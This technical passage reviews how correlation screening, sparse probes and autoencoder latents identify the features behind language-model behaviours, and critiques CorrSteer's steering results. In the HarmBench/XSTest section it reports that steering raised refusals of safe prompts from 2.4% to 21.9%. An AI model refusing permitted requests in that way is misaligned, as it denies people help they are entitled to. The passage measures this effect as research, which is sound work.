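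5. Search for the small set of latents with the lowest average error across behaviours, allowing each behaviour its own coefficients. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for larger sets.
6. Choose the size of the set by cross-validation, repeating the whole selection each time without the held-out prompts.

Each screening pass takes about as much computation as one step of SOMP. The exhaustive search is harder to transfer because it suits models with two or three terms. Choosing 20 latents from a shortlist of 40 would require 138 billion regressions. For a larger support, a researcher would have to replace the search with something like the row-wise penalised regression that Obozinski, Wainwright and Jordan analysed.

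The greatest difference is in the candidates. SISSO can include a product or a ratio as a column, so a linear model of a few columns can describe a nonlinear law. In a network, the candidates are only the latents that training produced. If a model refuses only when a request is both harmful and detailed, and no latent represents that combination, the table has no column for it.

A researcher could add products of latents as candidate features, but nearly all of them would be zero on every prompt and therefore useless. An average latent is active on the last token of only ten or eleven of the 4,000 prompts, so two independent latents are active together on an average of 0.03 prompts. SISSO has handled at least as many candidates as the 91 billion possible pairs, but it uses physical units to rule out many meaningless formulas in advance, and latents have no equivalent.

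## How few neurons or autoencoder features carry a concept

The theorems behind SIS and SOMP, and SISSO's search through pairs and triples, are useful only if a few columns account for the target, which is not guaranteed for a language model. Researchers first tested whether this holds for neurons by limiting how many a classifier could use.

### Probes with a limited number of neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained probes to detect more than 100 properties of text, such as the programming language of a file, the part of speech of a word or the occupation of a named person. Each probe could use at most $k$ neurons from one layer. The study covered seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

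The largest model has 16,384 neurons per layer, so there are about $10^{19}$ ways to choose five of them. Earlier work had ranked neurons one at a time by a score that is quick to compute, such as the difference between a neuron's mean activation on texts with and without the property, the mutual information between neuron and label, or the size of the neuron's weight in a probe with a lasso penalty. Gurnee and colleagues used the mean difference as a first filter and then applied one of two slower methods. The first repeatedly trains a probe on the remaining neurons and drops those with the smallest weights until $k$ remain. The second searches for the best set of $k$ neurons and proves that no other set fits better, which is feasible only for small $k$. The proof covers only the neurons that passed the filter.

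The mean difference $\Delta_j$ is closely related to the marginal correlation. If a share $\pi$ of the texts has the property and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of neuron $j$, then

$$r_j = \frac{\Delta_j\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma_j}.$$

Mean difference and correlation can rank neurons very differently unless the researcher rescales the activations first. Suppose half the texts have the property. Neuron A has an activation of 1 on half of the texts with the property and 0 on all other texts. Neuron B has an activation of 20 on 30% of the texts with the property and 25% of those without it, and 0 on the rest. B has the larger mean difference, 1 compared with 0.5 for A, but its correlation with the property is only 0.06, compared with 0.58 for A.

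A few neurons were enough to detect some properties. In the Pythia model with one billion parameters, one neuron responded to the word "return" only in Go code. Single neurons seemed to detect the phrase "social security" almost perfectly when it was compared with phrases containing one of its two words, but on a wider collection of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination observed.

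Gurnee and colleagues lowered $k$ from 256 to 1 and found that the effect of model size depended on the property. Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people with fewer neurons, while the number needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little with size. For some of the simplest properties, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace one general neuron with several specific ones. For example, where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals, a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting.

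A small $k$ shows that few neurons are enough to detect a property, but many more may be involved, because a sparse probe gains nothing from a second neuron that duplicates the first. Gurnee and colleagues also switched off single neurons that detected French. This raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, so the largest model depended little on that neuron to process French.

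### Latents against raw activations

If latents correspond to concepts, a probe on latents should need fewer inputs than a probe on neurons, and less training data than a probe on raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the second prediction on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each prompt and recorded the latents' activations on the last token in layer 20. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. Apart from the scaling, this is SIS followed by the lasso.

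The competing probes used the raw activations and five methods, from ordinary logistic regression to small neural networks. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its test score, once with latent probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, a latent probe was the best option on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them slightly lowered the average test score.

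Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help more when data were poor. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. Latents did not meaningfully improve results on average in any of these settings. On eight datasets with altered test prompts, such as translations, latent probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

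Earlier work had reported a small advantage for autoencoder latents when each latent's value for a prompt was its highest activation over all the prompt's tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that using this value raised the share of datasets on which latent probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, across 60 datasets. But the competing probes still used only the last token. When they could also combine tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

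These results don't show that concepts are diffuse. A single latent detected items related to Italy with an AUC of 0.989, meaning it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 98.9% of the time. But probes with 128 latents did better than probes with 16, and dense probes on raw activations usually did better still. Either the concepts extend beyond 128 latents or the autoencoder loses part of them in reconstruction, and this comparison doesn't show which.

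A good score from one latent can also be an accident of the data. A latent for strings of numbers, for example, identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78. Another, active mainly on punctuation, distinguished AI-written texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.82. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space.

### The case for neurons

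Neurons need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error, but until recently most researchers thought that behaviours involved too many of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this impression to what earlier comparisons measured. Those comparisons used the entries of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream, each of which mixes contributions from all its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves.

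Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They scored each neuron by multiplying two numbers, how much its activation changed when the subject went from singular to plural and how sensitive the model's preference between the two verbs was to that activation. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations. If the model still preferred the same verb, the kept neurons were sufficient for that preference. They also set only the highest-scoring neurons to their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

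About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, came close to passing both tests perfectly on held-out sentences. This count treats the same neuron on two different words as two. Circuits measured on the MLP's outputs instead had to be about 100 times larger. A better way of computing the sensitivities closed the remaining gap between neurons and latents. So a small support can exist among neurons, at least for a narrow grammatical choice between two words. But Arora and colleagues found it by measuring effects on the output, and did not test whether ranking by correlation would find the same neurons.

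Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models can be understood individually. The argument treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of poles have one main role and 7% have two related ones, while researchers do not yet understand the other 2 to 4%. Cammarata warns that the exact share depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as a single role.

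Screening can miss a neuron if its positive and negative poles share one column. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 on medical questions, −1 on legal questions and 0 on all others. Suppose also that medical and legal questions are equally common, and that the model refuses both equally often and more often than other questions. The neuron's covariance with refusal is then zero, although each pole predicts refusal. Giving each neuron two columns, $\max(a,0)$ and $\max(-a,0)$, where $a$ is its activation, fixes this. In Gemma 2 2B, this turns 239,616 neurons into 479,232 columns, slightly more than the 425,984 latents.

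A concept can depend on many neurons even when each neuron has only one role. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Yet they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still understand how the model recalled it.

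A neuron can look inconsistent when one considers only its inputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Correlating the neuron's activity with the topic of the prompt would link it to two unrelated subjects, even though its output is the same in both cases.

Two studies measured how many neurons a model needs in total, rather than how many carry one concept. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons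 23 open models had to keep active on each token. As model size increased in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

That number covers everything the model does with a token, including grammar, topic and style, so it is weak evidence about the support of one behaviour. It does show that the count can grow while the share falls, and the length of a shortlist depends on the count.

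There is now a strong case for screening neurons as well as latents. Neurons should not replace latents entirely, because they describe only the MLPs, whereas latents trained on the residual stream also capture what attention heads write there. A few readable units of either kind seem to predict less well than a trained classifier. In Part 2 of their work, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

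### How a learned dictionary dilutes a signal

During training, an autoencoder may also learn many specific latents where a researcher expects a single general one, which is known as feature splitting. The concept "request for dangerous information" might become separate latents for weapons, drugs, hacking and so on. Some splitting follows from the design of standard autoencoders, whose latents cannot be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) point out in *AbsTopK* that a concept with two opposite sides, such as male and female, therefore needs two latents or loses one side. They propose an autoencoder that permits negative activations, so that one latent can cover both.

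In absorption, a general latent stays inactive on some inputs that fit its concept because a more specific latent is active there. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a "math" latent that stays at zero on texts about algebra because an "algebra" latent is active. The penalty on active latents encourages this, because the algebra latent can represent both concepts by itself if its direction already includes the direction for mathematics.

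Splitting and absorption both leave a latent active on only part of its concept, and the cost for screening is easy to calculate. Suppose a concept is present in a share $\pi$ of the prompts, and a latent with activation 1 on all of them would have correlation $r$ with the behaviour. The actual latent is active on only a fraction $g$ of them, and these are no different from the rest in how often the behaviour occurs. Its covariance with the score falls by the factor $g$. Its standard deviation falls from $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$ to $\sqrt{g\pi(1-g\pi)}$, so the new correlation is

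$$r_g = r\sqrt{g}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-g\pi}} \;\approx\; r\sqrt g \quad\text{when } \pi \text{ is small}.$$

If $m$ equally rare latents divide the concept between them, $g = 1/m$ and each has a correlation of about $r/\sqrt m$.

Suppose the model refuses half of the 4,000 prompts from before, including all 160 in which the concept occurs. The last column of the table gives the number of latents that would do as well as the real ones by chance if all 425,984 latents were noise and just as rare. For instance, a noise latent active on ten prompts does as well as the real ones if the model refused all ten or answered all ten, which has a probability of 1 in 512.

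| Latents sharing the concept | Prompts per latent | Correlation of each | Noise latents that do equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 0.204 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.101 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.071 | about 1 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.050 | 832 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.035 | 26,624 |

Splitting the concept across eight latents does little harm here. With sixteen, more than 482 noise latents tie with the real ones, too many to fit on the shortlist, even though the concept predicts refusal perfectly. The average latent already has this problem, because it is active on the last token of only ten or eleven prompts. Using the highest activation over all tokens makes latents active on more prompts, so a concept can be split across more of them before screening fails, but a long prompt also gives irrelevant latents more chances to be active.

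The sixteen latents are never active together, so a regression on all of them still explains about as much variance as the single latent would. Adding up latents with similar directions before ranking would therefore restore the signal, if the researcher can tell which ones belong together. Splitting also enlarges the support. If each of five concepts becomes sixteen latents, a method such as SOMP has to find 80 columns instead of five.

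Absorption can also make a behaviour seem narrower than it is. If three quarters of the mathematical prompts concern algebra, the mathematics latent keeps $\sqrt{0.25}$, or half, of its correlation, while the algebra latent keeps 87%. The algebra latent then ranks higher, even if the behaviour occurs equally often in all of mathematics.

### Latents that disappear under paraphrase

A latent can also be inactive on some texts that have no evident difference in meaning from those that activate it. Tian and colleagues collected texts that activated a latent, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured the fraction of the new texts on which the latent was active, which they call its sensitivity. In an autoencoder with about one million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts,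 and 23 on at most a fifth.

Human judges found the new texts to be good matches, rating 79% of those that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its known examples, compared with 83% for real examples. The proportion of unreliable latents may be higher in the whole autoencoder, because the researchers excluded rare latents and those that needed a long context, which made up about 79% of the sample.

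*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how paraphrasing affects which latents are active in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero, so a latent just above the cutoff can drop out when a paraphrase slightly raises another latent's score. After paraphrasing, 94.1% of the active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

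Sensitivity fell most for rare latents, which Huang and colleagues defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. As the autoencoder grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and $k$ grew with it, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common latents fell from 0.998 to 0.956. Huang and colleagues then varied the number of latents and $k$ separately. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduced the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, but changing the number of latents made almost no difference.

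Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found lower sensitivity in wider autoencoders across seven designs. Their largest autoencoders had 65,000 to one million latents, so width may matter only above the sizes Huang and colleagues tested. Both results are reasons not to choose an autoencoder by reconstruction error alone, since adding latents or increasing $k$ tends to reduce that error.

If a latent drops out at random, the formula for $r_g$ applies again, with sensitivity as $g$. At a sensitivity of 0.585, the latent keeps about 76% of its correlation, and at 0.2 it keeps 45%. Moderate unreliability is a smaller problem for the ranking than splitting a concept sixteen ways. Unreliability is more serious when the failures follow a pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When they translated the test prompts into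 French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Researchers who screened only English prompts would miss this failure.

One precaution is to fill the table using several wordings of each prompt, and several languages if they matter. Another is to record each latent's score before the cutoff, because this score changes gradually where the activation jumps to zero. Huang and colleagues changed the training so that latents active on a text still score higher than competing latents on its paraphrases, which raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points.

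### How long the shortlist should be

A shortlist has to be longer than the support, because some noise variables outrank real ones. In Fan and Lv's simulations, it had to be roughly 6 to 28 times as long. Their columns were independent and their tables smaller, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

For a simple concept, such as a language, a topic or a fixed phrase, one to 16 features often predict well. Multiplying 16 by those ratios gives a shortlist of about 100 to 450, which is within the $n/\log n$ limit of 482 for 4,000 prompts. This assumes each relevant feature is active on at least 20 or so prompts. For rarer features, adding prompts that contain the concept will help more than lengthening the list.

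A shortlist would need about 1,250 to 5,600 neurons to include the 200 for subject-verb agreement, and the upper end exceeds the largest size Fan and Lv suggest, $n-1 = 3{,}999$. Agreement is one of the simplest things a language model does. Flattery or evasiveness can take many forms in many contexts and probably involves more features, so there is little evidence that a shortlist of a few hundred would be enough for either.

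The researcher can check this by fitting probes to the top 16, 128, 1,000 and 4,000 features, with a penalty on the weights, and comparing their accuracy on held-out prompts. If accuracy levels off by 128 features, a shortlist of several hundred is reasonable for prediction. If it is still rising at 1,000, the first thing to try is merging latents with similar directions and repeating the test. If accuracy still keeps rising after the merge, that suggests the behaviour is not sparse in these features, and a single direction fitted to all the activations may describe it better than any list of features.

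## Correlation screening of autoencoder features across eight benchmarks

One way to test whether a shortlist contains useful features is to change them and see what the model does. CorrSteer, which Cho and colleagues tested on the Gemma Scope latents, ranks latents by their correlation with success on a task and keeps at most one per layer. It then steers the model by adding their directions to the residual stream while the model writes its answer. The ranking is in effect SIS, though the shortlist is often much shorter than Fan and Lv suggest.

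The 2026 version of the paper covers eight tasks. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and SimpleQA asks for short facts. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, and the model succeeds if it refuses. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that only sound dangerous. The other two tasks come from BBQ, whose questions invite stereotyped answers. In ambiguous BBQ, the text does not say who did what, so the correct option is that the answer cannot be determined, while in disambiguated BBQ the text contains the answer.

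### From generated tokens to a steering vector

For each prompt, CorrSteer records latents on the tokens the model generates, not on the prompt. The multiple-choice tasks need only one token. For longer answers, CorrSteer takes each latent's highest activation over all generated tokens, which is called max-pooling. The behaviour score $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Cho and colleagues leave out the first of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, so 409,600 latents remain. With 4,000 prompts, the full table would have 1.6 billion entries. CorrSteer avoids storing it by keeping running sums and computing the correlation at the end as

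$$r_i = \frac{n\sum x_i y - \sum x_i \sum y}{\sqrt{\left(n\sum x_i^2 - (\sum x_i)^2\right)\left(n\sum y^2 - (\sum y)^2\right)}} .$$

Each latent needs only three sums of its own, so about 1.2 million numbers are enough, however many prompts there are.

The method then selects latents by one of three rules:

- **Single:** the latent with the highest positive correlation in the whole model.
- **All layers:** the latent with the highest positive correlation in each layer.
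- **Pruned:** the all-layers list, minus every latent that fails to improve accuracy on a validation set when the researcher steers with it alone.

The steering strength of latent $i$ is its average activation on the successful prompts,

$$c_i = \frac{1}{|\{j : y_j > 0\}|}\sum_{j:\,y_j>0} z_{ij},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is its activation on prompt $j$. At every generated token, the method adds $c_i$ times the latent's direction to the residual stream of its layer. The autoencoder itself is no longer necessary at this point.

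CorrSteer differs from SIS in two ways. First, SIS ranks by absolute correlation, whereas CorrSteer ignores latents that correlate with failure. Cho and colleagues found that steering with such latents did not help, and that using one per layer cut MMLU-Pro accuracy to 0.66%. This is a reason not to add their directions, but the latents may still be in the support. Second, CorrSteer's all-layers rule selects a latent from every layer. For MMLU, it includes a layer 1 latent with a correlation of 0.14, although layer 19 has one at 0.40 and may have several more above 0.14.

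### What steering changed

Cho and colleagues report averages for Gemma 2 2B over five random seeds, or three for GSM8K. Steering raised MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds. Refusals on HarmBench rose from 46.6% to 73.8%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

A deviation that large over three seeds suggests that one run collapsed. For example, two runs near 54% and one near 13% would give these figures. An earlier version of the paper reported only one GSM8K run, which scored 54.4% after steering, so the problem was not visible. Cho and colleagues think a fixed vector cannot adapt to the successive steps of a calculation. The steering strengths may also contribute, because the method estimates each one from unsteered runs but applies all 25 together, on up to 1,024 tokens in a row.

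On HarmBench, the latent selected in each of the 25 layers has a correlation of 0.69 to 0.78 with refusal. According to their automatic descriptions, these latents respond to patterns such as forms of "to be", first-person statements, denials and, in layer 1, semicolons. Since CorrSteer measures activations on the answer, it finds latents that are active while the model writes a refusal. Adding their directions causes the model to write more refusals, but they may not be the latents the model uses to recognise a harmful request.

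If they aren't, steering should also produce refusals where none are appropriate. Cho and colleagues tested different steering strengths and report the results on the project's website. At the default strength, refusals of harmful HarmBench requests rose from 46.4% to 60.4%, while refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose even more, from 2.4% to 21.9%. Cho and colleagues attribute the safety gains to better discrimination, but the breakdown they offer as evidence describes the unsteered model. At twice the default strength, HarmBench refusals fell to 7.5%, probably because the model no longer wrote coherent text.

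### Knowledge or formatting

An MMLU answer counts as correct only if the model outputs the right letter. Gemma 2 2B often outputs something other than A, B, C or D, so steering could improve the score without improving the model's knowledge. When Cho and colleagues restricted the unsteered model to the four letters, it scored 55.39%, almost exactly what the steered model scored without that restriction.

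A further result supports the same explanation. In a single run, steering with one latent gave 52.8%. Adding the autoencoder's decoder bias, a vector that is the same for every task, raised this to 55.4%. Cho and colleagues attribute the increase to better adherence to the answer format.

They also tried to separate the two explanations by removing all latents whose descriptions concerned structure or formatting. The remaining "semantic" latents still gave 55.1% on MMLU, and they conclude that 89% of the gain reflects knowledge. But the descriptions summarise the texts that activate a latent, not the effect of adding its direction, so a latent that responds to chemistry terms could still make an answer letter more likely as the next token. Repeating the comparison with both models restricted to the four answer letters would be a more direct test.

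Formatting also affects the comparison with fine-tuning, which retrains the model's weights. Fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples reached 55.75% on MMLU. It corrected about 1,600 answers and spoiled about 1,100, while steering corrected about 690 and spoiled about 185. Cho and colleagues call the spoiled share of these corrected and spoiled answers the side effect ratio, which is 0.41 for fine-tuning and 0.21 for steering. However, an answer that isn't one of the four letters is already wrong, so turning it into a letter can't spoil it. A method that mainly repairs formatting will therefore have a low ratio.

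Two control experiments tested whether the correlations matter. Steering with latents selected using shuffled success labels cut MMLU accuracy to 6.2%, or 28.6% with answers restricted to the four letters. Randomly chosen latents gave 6.3% and 28.7%. Both controls damaged the model so badly that, even with restricted answers, it scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The ranking therefore at least avoids harmful choices, but these controls cannot be used to measure how much the selected latents add.

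Neither control gave quite the results expected from the method's formulas. After shuffling, the researchers found a weak correlation of 0.038 in layer 1 and none in the other layers. If the 16,384 latents in a layer were independent normal noise, the largest positive correlation over 4,000 prompts would be about 0.06 by chance, so every layer should have had a candidate. A randomly chosen latent is also inactive on most prompts, so its average activation and steering strength should be close to zero, but the collapse suggests that the random latents received much larger strengths. A better control would use latents that match the selected ones in how often and how strongly they are active.

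### Mutual information and Fisher information

Correlation measures only how well a straight line relates activation to success. SPARE, an earlier steering method, instead uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the behaviour, whatever the shape of the relationship. According to *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), SPARE ranks the latents by mutual information and keeps the fewest that together account for a chosen share of the total, which can still be more than 50 in a single layer.

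Correlation and mutual information are closely related when a latent is either on or off and a behaviour either occurs or doesn't. If the association is weak, mutual information is approximately $r^2/2$, so both measures give nearly the same ranking. They differ more when the strength of the activation matters, for instance if the behaviour occurs at moderate activations but not at zero or very high ones.

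In practice, neither mutual information nor correlation seems clearly better. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared mutual information with the difference in mean activation, a close relative of correlation, on three tasks and two models. Each did better in three of the six comparisons. On Gemma 2 2B, steering with latents chosen by mutual information succeeded in 59.8% of cases where the prompt contradicted the model's knowledge, compared with 58.5% for the mean difference, but it did worse at making text less toxic (71.3% against 73.8%). They also found that replacing half of the top 100 latents with randomly drawn lower-ranked ones sometimes improved steering.

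Another method, DSG, scores latents by Fisher information, which is the average squared sensitivity of the model's log-probabilities to a small change in each latent. This comes closer to measuring an effect than correlation does, but it requires gradients and, in DSG's case, a pair of contrasting datasets. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned the model for three tasks and found that their pruned rule and SPARE both had lower side effect ratios than fine-tuning on all three. DSG had a lower ratio than fine-tuning only on GSM8K. This is weak evidence against Fisher information, because the methods differ in more than how they score latents.

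### Using one task's latents on another

Cho and colleagues selected latents separately for each task, but they also tested some of these sets on other tasks. The latents selected for MMLU raised accuracy on ambiguous BBQ from 59.1% to 64.0%, more than the 62.1% achieved with BBQ's own latents. The MMLU latents slightly lowered accuracy on disambiguated BBQ, from 75.4% to 74.6%.

The MMLU latents' advantage over BBQ's own list is less impressive than it looks, because they beat only a version of that list that contained some harmful latents. Removing the formatting latents from BBQ's list gave 63.9%, and pruning the list, which left 7 of 25 latents in one example, gave 66.0%. The transfer figures also seem to come from a single run, and accuracy with BBQ's own latents varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

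Cho and colleagues attribute the transfer to the tasks' shared multiple-choice format. But better formatting alone should not worsen performance on disambiguated BBQ. The MMLU latents may also have made Gemma more likely to answer that the answer can't be determined, which is always right on ambiguous questions and always wrong on disambiguated ones.

If tasks rely on the same components, their lists should overlap. Compared layer by layer, the published lists share the following numbers of latents.

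| Tasks | Gemma 2 2B, out of 25 | Llama 3.1 8B, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | 1 | 11 |
| MMLU and disambiguated BBQ | 3 | 9 |
| MMLU and ambiguous BBQ | 1 | 0 |
| Ambiguous and disambiguated BBQ | 0 | 0 |

Each layer has over 16,000 latents, so even one match by chance would be unlikely, and the exams and disambiguated BBQ therefore seem to share some components. But overlap does not predict transfer. In Gemma, the MMLU list shares more latents with the disambiguated BBQ list than with the ambiguous BBQ list, yet it worsens results on disambiguated BBQ and improves them on ambiguous BBQ. Low overlap is also weak evidence against shared components. Only the top latent in each layer counts, so two tasks that depend on the same pair of near-duplicates could each select a different one.

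Ranking latents separately for each task can miss one that is linked to both, as the two halves of BBQ show. In layer 19 of Gemma, a latent that responds to phrases about decisions and choices has a correlation of −0.46 with success on ambiguous BBQ and 0.23 with success on disambiguated BBQ. This makes sense, because picking a person is wrong on the first task and usually right on the second. CorrSteer selects the latent for neither task, since the first correlation is negative and another latent in that layer has a higher correlation with the second task. The average of the two correlations is only −0.12, so the latent would also rank low by average. Their root mean square is 0.36, so the pooling rule from multi-task SISSO would rank it fairly high. Shared sparsity allows a latent to have opposite coefficients on the two tasks, but a researcher would then have to steer it in opposite directions.

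A pooled ranking could be computed from CorrSteer's running sums without running the model again. The main difficulty is that the tasks have unequal amounts of data, with 108 training prompts for HarmBench and 4,000 for MMLU. Multiplying each correlation by the square root of the number of prompts, to equalise the noise, gives the best HarmBench latent a value of about 8 and the best MMLU latent about 25, so the pooled list would consist mostly of latents from exam tasks. Using 108 prompts from each task would avoid this but discard most of the data, so reserving some places for each task's top latents is probably better.

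In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) selected autoencoder latents in a neural network that controls small flying robots. To find latents for flying in formation, they pooled each latent's scores on several measures of that behaviour, such as the spacing between robots and how square the formation was. But they still selected latents separately for each of their three behaviours.

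### Checking the conditions for SIS

Fan and Lv's four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and none of them clearly holds for CorrSteer's data. Some violations are likely to cause more serious problems than others.

Condition 1 limits how fast the number of columns may grow with the number of prompts. A single table has no growth rate, so it is more practical to estimate how large correlations could get by chance. If all 425,984 latents in Gemma's 26 layers were independent normal noise, the largest correlation would be roughly 0.45 with 108 prompts and 0.075 with 4,000. The latents that CorrSteer selected have correlations of at least 0.69 on HarmBench and 0.11 on MMLU. The number of latents alone therefore does not explain these correlations.

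Condition 2 requires normal noise and columns that are spherically symmetric once decorrelated. Latents are far from meeting the symmetry requirement because they are never negative and usually zero. If a latent has activation 1 on 0.26% of prompts, which is about the average rate for a single token, and 0 on the rest, its standardised value is 19.6 on the prompts where it is active and −0.05 on the others. The outcomes are also binary, so the noise cannot be normal.

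Binary outcomes probably matter little when both outcomes are common, as on MMLU, because both groups of prompts are then large. Rare activations are a serious problem when successes are also rare, and SimpleQA provides an example. In Cho and colleagues' list for Llama 3.1 8B, nine of the 31 latents have a correlation of exactly 0.377. A latent that is active on a single prompt, and that prompt is one of $m$ successes among $n$, has a correlation of

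$$r = \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}} .$$

CorrSteer trains on 1,168 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions (27%). With seven correct answers, the formula gives a correlation of 0.377. CorrSteer therefore seems to have selected each of the nine latents because of a single prompt.

The correlation of 0.377 could be due to chance, even though normal noise would produce a maximum of only about 0.14 among a million latents. If just 1% of those latents were each active on exactly one training question, about 60 of them would match a correct answer by luck. Steering with the selected latents left Llama's SimpleQA accuracy unchanged at 0.43%. Excluding latents active on fewer than, say, 20 prompts would remove these chance matches, but with only seven correct answers there may be little left to find.

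Condition 3 requires every important variable to have a large enough coefficient and a marginal correlation that does not cancel out. Nobody can verify this without knowing which variables are important. CorrSteer raises the risk of losing important latents by ignoring negative correlations and keeping only one latent per layer. For 4,000 prompts, the rule $n/\log n$ would keep 482 latents, about 19 times as many as CorrSteer does. On HarmBench, the same rule would keep 23, close to CorrSteer's 25.

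The pruned rule can also discard useful latents. Its HarmBench validation set has about 12 prompts, so it keeps a latent only if steering with that latent alone produces a net gain of at least one refusal. In a single run on Gemma, pruning reduced HarmBench refusals from 67.5% to 51.8%, probably because it removed latents that had too little effect alone but contributed to the combined result.

Condition 4 limits the largest eigenvalue of the columns' correlation matrix, and Fan and Lv's theorem requires this eigenvalue to grow more slowly than $n$. If the average correlation between the $p$ columns is $\bar\rho$, the eigenvalue is at least $1 + (p-1)\bar\rho$. With 425,984 latents, an average correlation of 0.05 would make it at least 21,000, which is more than five times the number of MMLU prompts. An average above 0.01 would make it more than 4,000.

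The value 0.05 is illustrative, and the true average is hard to measure with few prompts. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) treats its correlations between latents with caution because many of them were never active on its 99 test prompts. The average may well be lower on MMLU, where the model generates a single token and two rare latents are seldom active together.

Max-pooling over long answers is more likely to make latents rise together, because a longer answer gives every latent more chances to reach a high activation. On HarmBench, answer length probably also differs between refusals and compliant answers. Many latents would then correlate with refusal only because of length, and those that track length best would rank highest. This might partly explain why the top latents in all layers score so similarly.

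Averaging over tokens instead of taking the maximum works poorly. When Cho and colleagues used averages, HarmBench refusals fell to zero, which they attribute to the dilution of brief activations. Conditional screening, which Barut, Fan and Verhasselt developed for cases where some variables are already known to matter, seems more promising. The researcher would include answer length in each latent's regression and rank latents by how much each adds beyond length. The researcher could also take the maximum over only the first 20 or so tokens of each answer.

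### Correlations that hold up across splits

Das and colleagues use a score that penalises unstable correlations. They divide their data into splits, compute the correlation $\rho_{js}$ of latent $j$ in each split $s$, and rank the latents by

$$S_j = \operatorname{mean}_s|\rho_{js}| - \operatorname{std}_s|\rho_{js}| .$$

Subtracting the standard deviation across splits from the mean correlation would lower the scores of the SimpleQA latents. With five splits, a latent that is active on just one prompt may have a correlation of 0.7 in the split containing that prompt, while its correlation counts as 0 in the other four. The mean is 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the score is −0.14. A latent with a correlation of about 0.3 in every split keeps a score close to 0.3.

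The score is much less effective against ordinary chance correlations. When a latent is active on many prompts and the splits are random, how much its correlation varies between splits depends mainly on their size. A noise latent whose correlation reaches 0.075 by chance over 4,000 prompts will typically have correlations scattered around 0.075 in the five splits, as will a latent with a real correlation of that strength, so both score about 0.04. The only ways to tell them apart are to collect more prompts or to test them on new ones.

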